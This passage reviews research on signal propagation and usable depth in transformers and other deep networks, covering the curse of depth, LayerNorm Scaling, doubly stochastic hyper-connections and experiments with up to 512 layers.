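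In Cowsik and colleagues' experiments, the two exponents together predicted the final test loss well, and the loss was lowest where both were zero. This goes further than the 2016 result, which only separated networks that trained from those that did not. They call zero exponents a necessary and sufficient condition for the lowest loss. That claim may be too strong, because they describe the edge of chaos in plain networks in the same terms, and many plain networks on the edge train badly. Their calculation also has every token attend to all others, whereas in models that generate text, each token attends only to itself and earlier ones.

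*Transformers Get Stable* uses signal propagation to design a network rather than to predict its loss. It derives formulas for the size of signals and gradients throughout a transformer and chooses the initial weights to keep both constant. This made it possible to train models with 1,000 layers.

### Very deep models in 2025 and 2026

Most recent language models normalise the input of each branch and leave the skip path alone, which is called Pre-Norm. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) explains that the signal on the skip path grows with depth as a result. If each layer adds an independent vector of length 1, the sum has length √L after L layers, so a later layer has to produce a much larger output to change the signal noticeably. According to *IMU-1* (2026), Sun and colleagues found in 2025 that later layers do contribute less, and called this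 the curse of depth. They proposed LayerNorm Scaling, which multiplies the normalised input of layer l by 1/√l.

*When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) points out that as such a network gets deeper, its late layers approach the identity and do little, but its Jacobian stays bounded. Gradients therefore need not become unstable, which distinguishes this problem from the one that Schoenholz and colleagues described. In the sparsity paper's experiments with 12 to 32 layers, the deeper models used their layers less effectively. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) found that the loss of language models falls in inverse proportion to depth, probably because many similar layers average out each other's errors.

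The growth of the signal motivated LayerNorm Scaling, but it does not predict how many layers a model can use. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) applied three measures of how much a model relies on its later layers and found no benefit from LayerNorm Scaling, which instead concentrated computation in earlier layers. Models that started shallow and gained layers during training did make more use of their depth. LayerNorm Scaling may have failed to help because it further reduces each late layer's share of the squared signal. If a branch's output shrinks along with its input, layer l adds only about 1/l to the squared signal, and the total grows as ln l. A late layer's share is then about 1/(l ln l), compared with 1/l without the scaling.

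*1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (2025) trained agents to reach goals without rewards or demonstrations, using networks up to 100 times deeper than is usual in reinforcement learning. To stabilise them, it adopted skip connections, layer normalisation and the Swish activation function from earlier work. Signal stability is a reason to choose these components, but it does not predict how deep a usable network can be.

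The Chinese company DeepSeek used a more explicit argument about signals. Its researchers started from hyper-connections, which replace the single skip path with several parallel copies of the signal and let each layer mix them:

X → B X + (output of the branch),

where X contains all the copies and B is a learned mixing matrix. Over many layers, the skip path multiplies the signal by a product of these matrices, which can grow or shrink exponentially as in a plain network. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, therefore restrict the mixing. As *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on a model that uses this design, explains, B has to be doubly stochastic: its entries are not negative, and every row and column sums to 1. A product of such matrices is again doubly stochastic, and no doubly stochastic matrix can lengthen a signal.

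Signal propagation directly determined this design, but the guarantee is the same at every depth, so it implies no limit on depth. It also covers only the skip path, not the branches. On that path, the average of the copies passes through unchanged, but differences between them can fade. If each layer keeps 90% of each copy and replaces the rest with the average, these differences have a depth scale of 9.5 layers unless the branches renew them.

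*LayerRoPE* (2026) measured usable depth by training transformers with up to 512 layers, tuning the learning rate separately for each design at every depth. Post-Norm, which normalises the signal after adding each branch, diverged from 192 layers. LayerNorm Scaling became worse beyond 96 layers, as did Peri-Norm, which normalises both the input and the output of each branch. Pre-Norm stopped improving after 256 layers and was worse at 512. DeepNet, an earlier design for very deep transformers, improved with each increase in depth. The paper's own method, which widens the skip path, reached a lower loss than DeepNet at every depth. Even among designs with skip connections and normalisation, the order in which a network adds, scales and normalises its signals can change its usable depth several-fold.
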